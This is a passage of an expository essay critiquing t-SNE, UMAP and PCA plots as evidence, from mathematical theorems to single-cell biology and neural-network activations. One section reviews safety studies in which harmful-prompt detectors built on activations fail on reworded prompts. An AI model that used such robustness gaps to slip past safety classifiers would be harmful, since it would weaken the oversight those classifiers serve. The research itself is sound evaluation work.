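At a perplexity of 1, t-SNE assigns all the probability to each point's nearest neighbour. Bergam and colleagues proved that a dataset with no clusters and one with a silhouette score of 0.42 can then become indistinguishable to t-SNE once a point at the mean is added to each. Few natural datasets contain a point exactly at their mean, but researchers add one when they plot a group's average alongside its members.

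t-SNE has the opposite problem with outliers, which it can show as much less extreme than they are. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by the gap between it and the other points, divided by the diameter of those points. (A diameter below 1 counts as 1.) In any stationary plot of a large dataset, this ratio is at most about 3.3, however remote the outlier is in the data. Each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 even if its nearest neighbour is very far away, so an outlier always has some attraction to the others. If it were too far out in the plot, this attraction would exceed the repulsion and pull it back.

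Outliers in actual plots were much less visible than the bound allows, with ratios seldom above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA separated most of the fraudulent records from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them together.

The researchers compared both kinds of added point on 2,225 BBC news articles about five topics, each of which a language model had turned into a list of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 points near the averages of articles halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not damage the visible clusters, because t-SNE absorbed the outliers into them. A t-SNE plot with clear clusters is therefore poor evidence that a dataset has no outliers.

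### One dot as the best plot

If all the data points are exactly the same distance apart, all the neighbour probabilities are equal. t-SNE can match them exactly by putting all the points in one place, which makes all the similarities in the plot equal and the Kullback-Leibler divergence zero. With more than three points, no other arrangement does this, because at most three distinct points in the plane can be equidistant. Li and Mossel conclude that the best possible t-SNE plot of such data is a single dot. A perplexity of n − 1 or more gives the same result for any dataset of n points, because it makes all the neighbour probabilities equal.

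They also proved a version of the result for less artificial data. Random points on a sphere of very high dimension are almost equidistant, and t-SNE's global optimum places nearly all of them within a tiny disc in the plot. The theorem assumes the same fixed Gaussian width for every point. In practice, t-SNE with a perplexity of 30 shrinks the widths until small differences in distance matter again, which weakens the effect.

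Li and Mossel showed this compromise by running a standard t-SNE program on points from spheres of increasing dimension, with early exaggeration extended to half of the run. For an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, the plot kept many neighbours together. In five dimensions, it mixed points from opposite sides. In 20 dimensions, the layout shrank rapidly during early exaggeration and then expanded again, keeping even less of the original structure. In 100,000 dimensions, the intermediate and final layouts were smaller still.

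Some of this loss affects every method. Li and Mossel proved that, for up to 2^d random points on a sphere in d dimensions, any map to the plane puts almost every point very close to another that is far from it in the data. The equidistant case is harder to call a failure, because such data have no structure to show.

They then removed a wide band around the equator of a 20-dimensional sphere, leaving 1,000 points in two caps. t-SNE showed the caps as two distinct clusters, but the arrangement within each cluster had almost no relation to the points' original positions. In data like these, a reader can reasonably trust the two groups but not which points are neighbours inside them.

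### When t-SNE is guaranteed to find clusters

*Stochastic Neighbor Embedding separates well-separated clusters* (Shaham and Steinerberger, 2017) gave the first such guarantee. It applies to the best possible plot from SNE (t-SNE's predecessor) and some variants. Later researchers pointed out that the result is informative only when there are many more clusters than points in each cluster, which is unrealistic.

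Linderman and Steinerberger studied the gradient descent that produces a t-SNE plot, rather than the plot with the lowest loss. In their definition, every pair of points in a cluster has a neighbour probability pᵢⱼ above a certain minimum. They proved that during early exaggeration, each cluster's diameter in the plot shrinks exponentially until it reaches a limit that depends on how strongly its points are connected to points outside the cluster. With their recommended settings, the diameter falls by roughly a tenth at every step, so about half a percent of it is left after 50 steps. The usual settings also meet the theorem's conditions for up to about 20,000 points.

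Two clusters that shrink could still land on the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger argue that this is extremely unlikely from a random start, but do not prove it. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) supplied the missing proof in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*. They call a cluster fully visible if any two of its points are at most half as far apart in the plot as either is from any point outside the cluster.

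Their theorem requires distances within each cluster to be concentrated around one value. If a cluster's typical squared distance is b, every pair of its points must have a squared distance of at least b/(1 + γ), and each point must be within squared distance b of just over half the cluster. Squared distances between two clusters must be at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of their b values, so clusters with more uniform distances need a smaller gap. If these conditions hold and no cluster is too small, t-SNE with early exaggeration makes every cluster fully visible with high probability.

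t-SNE can separate spherical Gaussian clouds in d dimensions when their centres are only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, although each cloud has a radius of about d^(1/2). Suppose two clouds in 10,000 dimensions each have a radius of 100 and their centres are 50 apart. The squared distance between two points is about 20,000 within a cloud and 22,500 across clouds. The silhouette score is only 0.06, but the difference of 2,500 is about nine times the typical variation in squared distance, so neighbours almost never come from the wrong cloud. When Arora and colleagues plotted ten clouds with centres half a radius apart, t-SNE separated the clouds but PCA merged them.

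The t-SNE guarantees are consistent with the impostor theorem. Linderman and Steinerberger define clusters by neighbour probabilities, which are identical for a dataset and its impostor, so their guarantee applies equally to both. Adding a constant to all squared distances narrows the relative gap between clusters but also makes the distances within them more uniform, so if all clusters have the same b, an impostor still satisfies the condition of Arora and colleagues with a smaller γ. The guarantees show that t-SNE is good at finding faint clusters, and for the same reason a reader can't tell from a plot whether the clusters were faint.

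The guarantees also cover only the layout at the end of early exaggeration, usually with an exaggeration factor far larger than the default. Later steps could spoil that layout, although Li and Mossel's two caps stayed separate to the end. A visible cluster need not come from a separate region of the original data. Arora and colleagues proved that t-SNE can isolate the tighter of two Gaussian clouds that share a centre.

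Some real clusters do not meet these conditions. Haridas and Murray cite a 2021 study by Yang, Chen and Corander, who found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE did not show. Changing the perplexity or the optimisation method did not help.

### Noise adds a constant too

The impostor's extra dimensions look contrived, but ordinary measurement noise does nearly the same thing. Landa and Cheng (2022) explain this in *Robust Inference of Manifold Density and Geometry by Doubly Stochastic Scaling*. Let each recorded point be yᵢ = xᵢ + ηᵢ, where xᵢ is the clean value and ηᵢ is independent noise. In many dimensions the noise vectors are almost perpendicular to one another and to the differences between clean points, so

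‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² ≈ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + ‖ηᵢ‖² + ‖ηⱼ‖².

If every noise vector has a squared length of about c, all squared distances increase by about 2c, and the increase cancels in the neighbour probabilities. Lee and Verleysen had already argued in *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants* (2011) that this cancellation is why SNE and its relatives work better than methods that preserve distances. In an experiment by Bergam and colleagues, the points in two Gaussian clouds became almost equidistant as the number of dimensions rose from 250 to 4,000, but their t-SNE plots stayed much the same.

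The impostor theorem therefore applies to ordinary noisy data, and whether t-SNE exaggerates the clusters depends on the reader's question. A biologist asking whether two cell types differ once noise is set aside may get a better answer from t-SNE than from the raw distances. But the plot can badly mislead a reader who wants to know how far apart two groups are compared with the variation within them, because t-SNE may have removed most of that variation.

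The cancellation fails when some points are noisier than others. In the probabilities around point i, the term ‖ηᵢ‖² is the same for every neighbour and cancels, but ‖ηⱼ‖² varies between neighbours and remains. As a result, the noisier a point is, the farther it seems from all the others. The point inserted at the mean is an extreme example. Averaging has removed almost all of its noise, so it seems close to every other point. Landa and Cheng correct for unequal noise by rescaling the table of similarities until every row and column adds up to one. They tested this on single-cell data, where the level of technical noise varies by cell type.

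### The dispute over single-cell plots

Biologists have argued over the same issue in real data. In single-cell genomics, researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and usually show the result as a t-SNE or UMAP plot. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) called such plots "counter-productive" for exploring data.

They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot and in the original data, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The average was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to keeping fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours. For each cell type, they also ranked the other types by distance. The rankings in the plot and in the data had a correlation of at most 0.4. Within groups of equidistant or neighbouring cells, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance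 was 4 to 200 times higher in the plot than in the data.

These distortions could reverse a conclusion. Chari and Pachter used two different programs to merge two datasets of pancreas cells. In the full data both programs had mixed the cells about equally well, but in the UMAP plots one appeared to have succeeded and the other to have failed.

Their best-known demonstration was Picasso, a neural network trained to arrange cells in any chosen shape, such as an elephant, while preserving distances. The elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better, on preserving both the distances between cell types and the spread within each type.

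Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced those scores in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, using the same three datasets, but argued that both measures concern only distances. They added measures of neighbourhoods and clusters. With t-SNE and UMAP, a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the plot predicted its type with more than 90 percent accuracy, compared with less than 62 percent for PCA and the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP also kept more than 15 percent of each cell's exact neighbours, while PCA and the elephant kept less than 5 percent. The silhouette scores for t-SNE and UMAP were more than 0.3 higher.

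This convincingly answers the claim that t-SNE plots are as arbitrary as a plot shaped like an elephant. No method kept more than 40 percent of a cell's exact neighbours, which agrees with Chari and Pachter's finding that most are lost. But a cell's new neighbours in a t-SNE plot are usually other cells of the same type.

The evidence on labels is less clear. Chari and Pachter found that neighbours in the plot predicted labels worse than neighbours in higher-dimensional versions of the data. Lause and colleagues found that the plots did as well as the original data or better. The two groups used different numbers of neighbours and partly different datasets. The original studies had also derived many of the cell-type labels by clustering the same measurements, which could favour methods based on neighbours.

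Lause and colleagues addressed this problem with simulated cells of known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types. But the simulated data was built to contain clusters, so the test shows that t-SNE can find real clusters, which the mathematical guarantees also cover. The test can't measure how often t-SNE displays clusters that don't exist.

Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original gene data. They take this as a sign that noise hides the clusters in high-dimensional distances, so a useful plot shouldn't preserve those distances. Bergam and colleagues would call the same increase exaggeration. We can't tell from the score alone which reading is right, because removing noise and adding a false gap both raise it.

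The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Lause and colleagues agree that the plots distort distances, and they advise against using the coordinates in further calculations. They recommend the plots for forming hypotheses, which researchers should then test in the original data. De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak, take a similar view and report that such plots helped them notice mislabelled and duplicated samples. Chari and Pachter would rather skip the plot, compute mixing and distances directly, and show relationships between groups with tree diagrams or heat maps. An analyst who tests every cluster in the original data could accept either position.

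### Separation in the original distances

To test a suspected cluster, an analyst can go back to the original data and compare distances within the group with distances between it and the nearest other group. The groups should come from labels that existed before the plot, such as the experimental treatment each cell received. If the groups come from the plot itself, the distances will partly reflect where the analyst drew the boundaries, and even a continuous cloud cut in half will seem to have two parts.

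The silhouette score is a reasonable start, but noise can make it very low for real groups, as it did for the two clouds in 10,000 dimensions. Comparing the gap with the ordinary variation in distances, and measuring how often a point's nearest neighbours share its label, is more informative. Shuffling the labels and repeating the calculation shows what scores chance would produce. A result well above the shuffled scores means the groups differ. To establish a gap, the analyst also needs to look for points between the groups in the full space.

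The PCA variance shares help explain why the plot differs greatly from the distances. If t-SNE shows wide gaps and the first few components account for very little of the variance, the clusters may be real but small compared with the other variation in the data. Counting how often each point appears among the nearest neighbours of others will reveal a central point that is distorting the plot, and removing that point shows whether the clusters return.

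Agreement between two algorithms is weaker evidence when they share a method or an input. Linderman and Steinerberger warn against using t-SNE and spectral clustering to verify each other, because t-SNE's early exaggeration phase behaves like spectral clustering. Chari and Pachter make a similar point about standard single-cell software, which gives the clustering and plotting programs the same table of nearest neighbours. If that table is misleading, both programs will reproduce the error.

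## Plots of a network's hidden layer offered as evidence

A biologist who sees a strange cluster of cells can look up which genes are active in it. Activations have no such plain meaning, so papers on neural networks often have to rely on the plot itself as evidence. In a well-known early example, DeepMind published a network in 2015 that learned to play Atari games from the screen. For Space Invaders, the researchers recorded the last hidden layer during two hours of play, plotted the activations with t-SNE, and coloured each point by the future score that the network predicted. Similar screens lay close together, and so did some screens that looked different but had similar predicted scores.

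Part of that pattern was bound to appear, because the network calculates its predictions as weighted sums of the numbers in that layer. Nearly identical activations must therefore give nearly identical predictions, and any method that keeps neighbours together will show patches of similar colour. The observation about different-looking screens is more interesting, but testing it requires measuring distances in the layer itself. The following year, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) listed t-SNE as a popular way to judge what a model has learned.

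### Nine kinds of damaged surface

In *MS-SSE-Net*, Khan, Waqar and colleagues (2026) built a network that sorts photographs of cracked surfaces into nine classes, including brick, tile, road and cob (a building material made of earth and straw). They added a new module to DenseNet201, an existing image network, and accuracy on 4,204 test images rose from 98.62 to 99.31 percent, a drop from 58 errors to 29.

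They then made a t-SNE plot of the new network's features, found "dense, well-isolated clusters" for most classes, and said the distances between clusters demonstrated superior discriminative power. The accuracy already shows that the network can tell the classes apart, so the plot adds only the apparent width of the gaps, and t-SNE provably can't measure their real width.

Khan and colleagues call the plot of DenseNet201's own features "visually similar" to the new network's, with more overlap between decks, walls and pavements. The overlaps match the errors. DenseNet201 mistook 14 decks and 14 pavements for walls, compared with 5 and 4 for the new network. But the table of errors gives this information more precisely. The paper reports no perplexity, starting layout or number of runs, so a reader can't tell whether the small difference between the plots would appear in another run.

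The most isolated clusters, according to the paper, were cob, concrete and tile. The dataset has 100 photographs of cob and 85 of tile. To balance the classes, the researchers flipped, rotated, cropped and brightened these until they had 50 versions of each photograph. The counts in their tables suggest that all versions of a photograph went into the same set, training or test, in which case the 450 test images of tile come from nine photographs. Fifty versions of one photograph will form a tight clump in almost any layout. If the versions were spread across both sets, the network had already been trained on versions of most of the test photographs. A plot with one point per photograph would have been more informative.

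### Four measures for six points

Several measures can show how far a plot departs from the data, and six points are enough to illustrate them. Suppose three inputs belong to class A and three to class B, and a layer places all six along a line. The calculation is the same in any number of dimensions.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the data | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
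| Position in the plot | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 12 |

In the data, A3 and B1 are closer than any other pair. The plot puts a wide gap between them.

Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of points whose nearest neighbour has the same label. If several neighbours are used, a point's label must match the majority label among them. In the data, the accuracy is 67 percent (4 out of 6), because A3 and B1 are each other's nearest neighbours. In the plot, it is 100 percent.

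The share of neighbours preserved does not depend on the labels. It is the proportion of each point's k nearest neighbours in the data that are also among its k nearest in the plot, averaged over all points. With k = 1, only A1 and B3 keep their nearest neighbour, so the share is 33 percent.

Trustworthiness looks at the false neighbours, those that are among the k nearest in the plot but not in the data, and penalises each one according to how distant it really is:

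T = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ (r − k).

Here n is the number of points, r is a false neighbour's rank by distance in the data, and the sum runs over all false neighbours. The example has four false neighbours, and each ranks second in the data and so adds 1. The largest possible total is 24, so T = 1 − 4/24 = 0.83.

The silhouette score, which compares distances within a group with distances to the nearest other group, is 0.38 in the data and 0.77 in the plot.

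Trustworthiness alone would make this plot look faithful, because every false neighbour ranked just outside the true nearest neighbours in the data. (With many points and few neighbours, even a random layout scores about 0.5.) To detect the false gap, one has to calculate the silhouette or the nearest-neighbour accuracy in the data and compare it with the value in the plot. Calculating both numbers in the original features would have tested the claim that the damage classes are isolated.

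In *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (2025), the researchers ran t-SNE on the features that an image model had computed for 73,000 pictures. They clustered the two-dimensional positions, used the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, and sorted 1,000 test pictures into 43 groups. Because the score was calculated from the t-SNE positions, it helps describe the layout but is not evidence that the features form 43 groups. The researchers also arranged the pictures by a one-dimensional t-SNE and saw a smooth transition. t-SNE is designed to place similar pictures near each other, so the sequence would look smooth locally even if the pictures had no overall order.

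### Two kinds of component in a language model

In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) offer better evidence for their claim of separate groups. Each block of a language model contains an attention component, which brings in information from earlier words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. They recorded the outputs of both components in the middle blocks of GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B while the models processed passages from old books. In both models, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs occupied different regions of the PCA and UMAP plots.

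The PCA plots are the stronger evidence, because projection can't create a gap that the data lack. But the points in those plots are averages over 128 passages for GPT-2 and 64 for LLaMA, and averages can separate cleanly while the individual activations overlap. The UMAP plots show half a million individual activations, but UMAP can create gaps that the data lack. Plotting the individual activations on the same PCA plane would have shown whether they separate too, as would a nearest-neighbour accuracy for the two types of component.

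The separation also may not reflect anything the models have learned. An attention output blends information from many positions, while an MLP output depends on only one, so the two might differ even before training. Ning and colleagues did not include an untrained model for comparison.

They used only PCA to study how activations change with position in the text, because UMAP does not preserve geometric shapes. They plotted all 15 pairs of the first six components, and for GPT-2 they saw the helix that others had already found in the vectors the model uses to mark position. But activations averaged over many passages may change smoothly from one position to the next, so confirming the helix from the plots would require comparing them with null data of the same smoothness.

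### Harmful and harmless prompts

Safety researchers use these plots to check whether a language model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, picked one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention component) at random and plotted its activations in every layer with t-SNE. Harmful and safe prompts were "well-separated across all layers", while correct and incorrect answers to common-sense questions were much harder to tell apart. Simple classifiers trained on the activations also identified harmful prompts almost perfectly from the earliest layers, but on the answers they did no better than chance for the first 11 layers and reached only a little over 60 percent accuracy later. Hu and colleagues concluded, partly from these results, that models refuse harmful requests based on shallow cues and not reasoning.

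The classifiers used the activations themselves, so t-SNE did not create this separation. The weakness is the choice of prompts, because the two groups differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harmfulness. The harmful prompts came from two collections made for safety research, and the harmless ones from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google. In the common-sense task, both groups used questions from one source, each followed by the same introductory phrase and then an answer. Some of the contrast between the tasks may therefore come from how the researchers assembled the data.

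In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of phrasing. They had a language model rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". In PCA plots of three models, the rewrites clustered with the originals.

They also trained classifiers on the activations. For one small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, a classifier labelled 99 percent of the harmful prompts in one collection as harmful, but only 24 percent of the rewrites as harmless. When the researchers rephrased the rewrites without changing their meaning, that figure rose to 83 percent. A method that only counts words and short phrases usually scored above 95 percent on the original task. The activation classifiers often failed almost completely on collections that were not in their training data, and one fell from 99.4 percent to 0.4 percent.

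When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of the models answered correctly more than 96 percent of the time. A model can therefore make a distinction that doesn't dominate a plot of its activations. The overlap in the PCA plots also doesn't prove that the rewrites and the originals are inseparable, because they may differ along a component that the plots omit.

The choice of harmless prompts matters in other studies too. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a way to detect harmful prompts from changes in a model's uncertainty. The separation between harmful and harmless prompts shrank when the researchers replaced everyday requests with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as drug use in a story.

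Recolouring the plot is an easy way to look for this problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) presents t-SNE plots of tissue images with the same points coloured first by cancer type and then by hospital. The points showed some clustering by cancer type, but generally more by hospital. Hu and colleagues could have coloured their harmful prompts by source. Two clusters, one for each collection, would suggest that the plot reflects where prompts came from at least as much as how harmful they are.

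Researchers can also measure the separation without a plot. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divided the activations of 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts into regions and looked for regions with only harmful members. As a control, the researchers grouped the prompts by their words alone, using the same number of clusters. Only 27 percent of the harmful prompts fell into wholly harmful clusters, so the researchers ruled out wording as the explanation. This design is much better than judging a picture, but the control may be too weak, because Wang and colleagues separated similar collections almost perfectly with a classifier trained on labeled word counts.

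Some safety papers caution readers against concluding too much from their plots. *SALLIE* (2026), which presents a detector for attacks on a model's safeguards, includes a PCA plot in which image-based attacks form fairly coherent regions. The paper warns against taking the plot as evidence that attacks and normal inputs are linearly separable overall.

### An arc through the stages of eye disease

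Claims of a continuous progression are common in work on diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that doctors grade by severity. In 2017, *Reconstructing cell cycle and disease progression using deep learning* showed a t-SNE plot of a network's activations for 8,000 retinal photographs. The four severity groups lay in order from healthy to severe, and only adjacent groups overlapped, although the network was never given this order.

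The plot somewhat supports the claim that the groups are ordered, because the grades came from outside the plot. But four groups can line up in only 12 ways, if a sequence and its reverse count as one, so a random order would match the grades one time in 12. Measuring the average distances between the groups in the full activations would be a firmer test.

A 2019 paper, *Study of the Application of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, drew a red arc through a t-SNE plot to show the disease advancing from grade 0 to grade 3. Grade 4, the most severe, lay next to grade 2 instead of continuing the arc. The arc also crossed a sparse stretch between grades 1 and 2, which the paper interpreted as a big change in the retina between those grades.

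The arc could support an order for four of the five grades, but it can't show that the underlying data are curved, since t-SNE bends and breaks straight lines. For the same reason, the sparse stretch is weak evidence of a gap. Even a real gap might come from training, which rewards a network for separating the grades. The researchers could have used the original activations, which had 416 numbers each, to compare the distance between grades 1 and 2 with the distances between other adjacent grades. They would have needed measurements of the retina itself to draw a conclusion about it.

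*Automated diagnosis of plus form and early stages of ROP* (2026), on an eye disease of premature babies, interprets its t-SNE plot in the same way. The plot shows clusters for four stages, which the paper calls a "progression-aligned manifold". Four labels can't establish a smooth curve, because they contain no information about changes within a stage. A continuous measurement, such as blood vessel width, could help if it rose steadily along the supposed path inside each cluster.

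*Contrastive Image-Metadata Pre-Training for Materials Transmission Electron Microscopy* (2026) presents a similar plot more carefully. The researchers ran t-SNE once on the features of 733 microscope images and coloured the result by each of seven instrument settings. One setting, the gain, showed a clear gradient. They reported the perplexity, the distance measure and the PCA initialisation. They also warned that the content of the images shapes the layout too, so any gradient reflects only one of several factors.

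When the true order is known, a rank correlation can be computed instead of judging by eye whether a gradient is smooth. It is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. *Neighbor Embedding for High-Dimensional Sparse Poisson Data* (2026) used this correlation to compare its new method with nine others on data simulated from a known hidden position, and the new method came second. The paper also treats the smooth colours in its plot as evidence that the method had recovered the manifold, but a straight line coloured by position would look just as smooth.

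### Dead salmon and random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, which found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the statistical test by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures from research on neural networks. Several methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, even though such networks have learned nothing. Maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier can still look sensible after its weights are randomised. Classifiers trained on random activations can recover grammatical information. Methods that search for meaningful features or small working circuits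 also find them in random networks.

The paper proposes a test. The analyst chooses a score, calculates it for the trained network, and repeats the whole analysis on B copies with random weights. If m of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, none of which matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048.

The researchers tried this with 100 random copies on three tasks. In the first, they trained simple classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. In the second, the classifiers identified parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.

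For the third task, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from another model's activations for the place names. The model was Pythia-160m, and this time they randomised the later layers and kept the trained word vectors. The word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in location, and the activations after the random layers still explained about 38 percent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network.

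The other layers may still contain the information despite these results. A random layer scrambles its input but can leave much of it recoverable, so a high score may reflect information that was already in the words. Comparing against the random copies shows how much training added to the score.

The paper doesn't test t-SNE or UMAP plots, but others have shown that the same concern applies to them. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (2017) reports that t-SNE partly grouped images of handwritten digits by class before they had passed through any learned layer. In *Visualizing the geometry of labeled high-dimensional data with spheres* (2021), t-SNE already separated the digits in the raw images, and its plots did not show how the classes moved apart from layer to layer. Clear clusters in a plot of a hidden layer are therefore weak evidence that the network created them.

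To apply the test to a plot, an analyst needs a number, such as nearest-neighbour accuracy in the full activations. If that accuracy were 95 percent in the trained damage network and 93 percent in the best random copy, most of the separation would have come from the photographs.

A plot that passes the test can still be inaccurate, because t-SNE may draw wide gaps between groups that training has barely separated. Comparing with a network that has random weights also doesn't correct for confounded prompts, because a trained network can learn to represent phrasing.

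### Plots as a source of hypotheses

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, and plots of activations have been most useful for this kind of work. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (2021) plots successive layers of a network that classifies small pictures of clothing. The bags split into two groups, and when the researchers looked at the pictures, they found purses in one and a mixture of clutches and satchels in the other. The split weakened in later layers, which makes sense because training rewarded the network only for recognising a bag. The 2017 plots of handwritten digits showed a similarly surprising split, with separate clusters for 2s with and without a loop.

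Nobody had labelled the two kinds of bag or the two kinds of 2, so no score based on the existing labels would have revealed either split. Plots have an advantage here over the measures above, which all require the analyst to know what to look for.

A plot can also suggest a shape. In *the world inside neural networks*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, reports that activations for images of a car formed a string, with neighbouring points matching neighbouring positions of the car. The company treated this as a hypothesis about how the model represents position and tested it with an intervention.

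A suspected split should be tested on inputs that did not suggest it. An analyst who notices two kinds of bag in one half of the pictures can ask someone who has not seen the plot to sort the other half by eye. The analyst can then measure nearest-neighbour accuracy for those new labels in the full activations of the trained network and its random copies. The trained network's accuracy tests whether the layer separates the two kinds, and comparing it with the random copies' accuracy tests whether training is responsible.

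## Months and years in language models: a real curve explained by word statistics

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) predicted the shapes that words for months and years make in plots of activations, using how often the words occur near one another. For most plots of activations, nobody has worked out in advance what shape the points should make.

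They compared the predictions with word vectors made from the English Wikipedia and with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. They recorded the activations for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". In both, PCA placed the months in a circle in calendar order and the years from 1700 to 2020 along an open curve, which bends in the first two components and ripples in the later ones.

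PCA only projects the data, so it can't bend a straight line. The years must therefore follow a curved path in the original space. But the same equations describe both this path and the horseshoe of the House members, which limits what anyone can conclude from the curve.

### From word counts to coordinates

The calculation starts by counting pairs of words that occur within 16 words of each other, with closer pairs counting for more. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of all such pairs that consist of words i and j, and let Pᵢ be the overall frequency of word i. If words fell at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The entry for the two words in the co-occurrence table M is

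Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

A pair of words scores 0 if the two appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 if three times as often, and −1 if a third as often.

Word2vec, a method for learning word vectors, moves the vectors of words that often occur together closer to each other. In earlier work, Karkada and others showed that this is nearly the same as choosing vectors whose dot products match M as closely as possible. The best choice takes the eigenvectors of M and multiplies each by the square root of its eigenvalue, as classical MDS does with its own table of dot products. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the PCA plot of the months depends only on the 12 × 12 block of M for those months.

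The Wikipedia text had 2.72 billion words, and the vocabulary was the 25,000 most frequent. Karkada and colleagues computed the vectors from the eigenvectors of M instead of running word2vec, so algebra guarantees part of the agreement between their theory and these vectors. The Wikipedia data could still have contradicted their assumption about the entries of M.

### Only the gap matters

They assume that the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, so January and February have the same entry as July and August. They call this translation symmetry because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount doesn't change the entry.

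In the Wikipedia table, the average entry fell off exponentially as the gap between the two months or years grew, and pairs with the same gap had similar entries. For months, the exponential has to wrap around the year, since a mention of January near April may mean the next January or the last one. Only the diagonal, where each month is paired with itself, didn't fit. This matters little because, as with the impostor datasets, adding a constant along the diagonal doesn't change the eigenvectors. The fit for years also needed a constant offset, which centring removes.

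*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the test on the months of the year, using a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average entry for each gap between months accounted for 87 percent of the variance in the individual entries.

### A circle from four seasons

Four words are enough to show how a cycle becomes a circle. Suppose that the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones:

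(1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5)
(0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.2)
(0.2, 0.5, 1, 0.5)
(0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 1).

Replacing every season with the next one leaves this table unchanged, so shifting the entries of an eigenvector by one place gives another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. For example, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) both have eigenvalue 0.8. Plotting these two against each other puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), four evenly spaced points on a circle. A third eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), has eigenvalue 0.2. Used as a third coordinate, it raises spring and autumn and lowers summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle shape. Centring removes the fourth eigenvector, which is constant.

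For the twelve months, numbered m = 0 to 11, the eigenvectors come in pairs,

cos(2πnm/12) and sin(2πnm/12), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The last wave, n = 6, has no partner because its sine is zero at every month. If similarity decays exponentially and there are many evenly spaced points, the eigenvalue of pair n is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where a larger σ means similarity fades more slowly and the whole year has length 2. The slowest pair has the largest eigenvalue, so a two-dimensional plot shows a circle. The next pair goes round twice a year and produces the saddle that researchers had noticed in three-dimensional plots and compared to a Pringle crisp.

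Storan and colleagues found that the first four eigenvalues formed two approximate pairs, as the theory requires. Neighbouring months were a median of 31 degrees apart in the plane of the first pair and 66 degrees apart in the plane of the second, compared with 30 and 60 degrees for a perfect cycle.

A timeline of years has less symmetry than the cycle of months. Moving every year forward by one pushes the last year off the end, so the eigenvectors don't come in pairs with equal eigenvalues as they do for months. The two slowest waves are a rise and an arch, as in the House model, and plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe.

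### The equations of the House votes

Karkada and colleagues place the years evenly between −1 and 1 and let the similarity of x and y be exp(−|x − y|/σ). Diaconis and colleagues had placed the House members between 0 and 1 and used exp(−|x − y|). The two derivations lead to these results:

| | House members | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Rising wave | sin(a(x − ½)) | sin(kx) |
| Condition on its frequency | a cot(a/2) = −1 | tan k = −σk |
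| Arched wave | cos(a(x − ½)) + constant | cos(kx) + constant |
| Condition on its frequency | tan(a/2) = a/(2 + 3a²) | tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²) |
| Eigenvalue | 1/(1 + a²) | 2σ/(1 + σ²k²) |

Stretching the members' line until it runs from −1 to 1 doubles every distance. To keep the similarities the same, exp(−|x − y|) has to become exp(−|x − y|/2), which is the case σ = 2. The stretch also halves the frequency of every wave, so k = a/2. Substituting a = 2k turns the conditions for the House into

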